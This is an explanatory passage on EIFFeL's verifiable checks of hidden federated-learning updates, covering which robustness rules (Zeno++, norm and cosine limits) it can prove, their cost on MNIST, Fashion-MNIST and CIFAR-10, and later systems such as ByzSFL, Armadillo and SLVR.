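EIFFeL can check any rule that looks at one update at a time and consists of additions and multiplications with public settings. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested four:

- a limit on the update's length
- a limit on its distance from a gradient v that the server computes on clean data
- the Zeno++ test
- a rule based on the cosine between the update and the last change to the global model

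Zeno++ fits EIFFeL because its test needs only the update's inner product with v and the update's length. But EIFFeL's rule is public, so attackers know v, which Zeno++ would otherwise keep secret. They can then build updates that only just pass, such as the ones whose small harms add up over hundreds of steps. EIFFeL also assumes that every honest update passes, but about half of them failed in the CIFAR-10 experiments with Zeno++. A client in EIFFeL can test its update in advance, and Roy Chowdhury and colleagues expect it to sit out the round if the update fails. Its data stay private, but training loses its contribution.

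Zeno's own score is a much worse fit because it depends on the model's loss after a trial step, so the proof would have to cover a run of the whole network on every scoring sample. For the CIFAR-10 network with 545,000 weights described earlier, four images take about 24 million multiplications, or 45 per weight. The rules in EIFFeL's speed tests use about four multiplications per number in the update. The network also contains operations other than addition and multiplication, which would enlarge the proof further. Zeno also keeps the best m − b updates, so whether one passes depends on all the others. A fixed threshold would remove that dependence, but it would have to be chosen.

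### What does checking cost?

The cost grows in proportion to the length of the update, so Roy Chowdhury and colleagues first shortened updates with a random projection, which roughly preserves lengths and inner products. The table gives the cost per round for 100 clients, 10 of them malicious:

| Dataset | Model parameters | Numbers after shortening | Time | Data per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
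| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,000 | 2.4 s | 13.3 MB |
| Fashion-MNIST | 70,000 | 5,000 | 10.7 s | 65.8 MB |
| CIFAR-10 | 273,000 | 10,000 | 20.5 s | 132 MB |

The often-quoted 2.4 seconds applies to updates of only 1,000 numbers. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, accuracy was similar to applying the same rules to visible updates. On CIFAR-10 it was about 7% lower, which Roy Chowdhury and colleagues attribute to the projection. They ran the timing tests between two data centres. On a phone connection of 1 MB per second, moving 132 MB would take more than two minutes.

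Computing time also grows quickly with the number of clients, because each one checks all the others. With updates of 1,000 numbers, a round took 1.1 seconds with 50 clients and 10.4 seconds with 250. The size of the model matters even more. A client needed about 11 seconds of computing for an update of 10,000 numbers. At that rate, an unshortened update to a model with 1.2 billion parameters would take about 15 days per round, compared with Gauntlet's 84 seconds. Shortening updates doesn't help with loss-based scoring, because the server or the clients need the full update to run the model.

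### Can a hidden update have a loss score?

Later systems mostly use rules whose computation is easy to prove correct. In *ByzSFL* (2025), each client computes its own FLTrust weight and proves that it did so correctly, and the server adds up the encrypted updates. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) instead addresses a dishonest server, which must prove publicly that it computed the cosines, applied the threshold and averaged the accepted updates correctly. This kind of proof could suit a network like Bittensor, where everyone depends on the validator's choice, but it covers cosines, not losses.

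Adding checks can also weaken the privacy guarantee. *Armadillo* (2025) notes that some earlier protocols claim to protect clients from a malicious server, but nobody has proved them secure with their update checks included. Its own proof assumes a server that follows the protocol while trying to learn what it can.

*SLVR* comes closest to loss-based scoring. It uses secure multiparty computation to test hidden updates on the clients' private data, for example by measuring a model's accuracy on other clients' examples. The operator therefore doesn't need a public dataset, which would have to be updated as clients' data changed, but malicious clients that falsify scores become a problem again.
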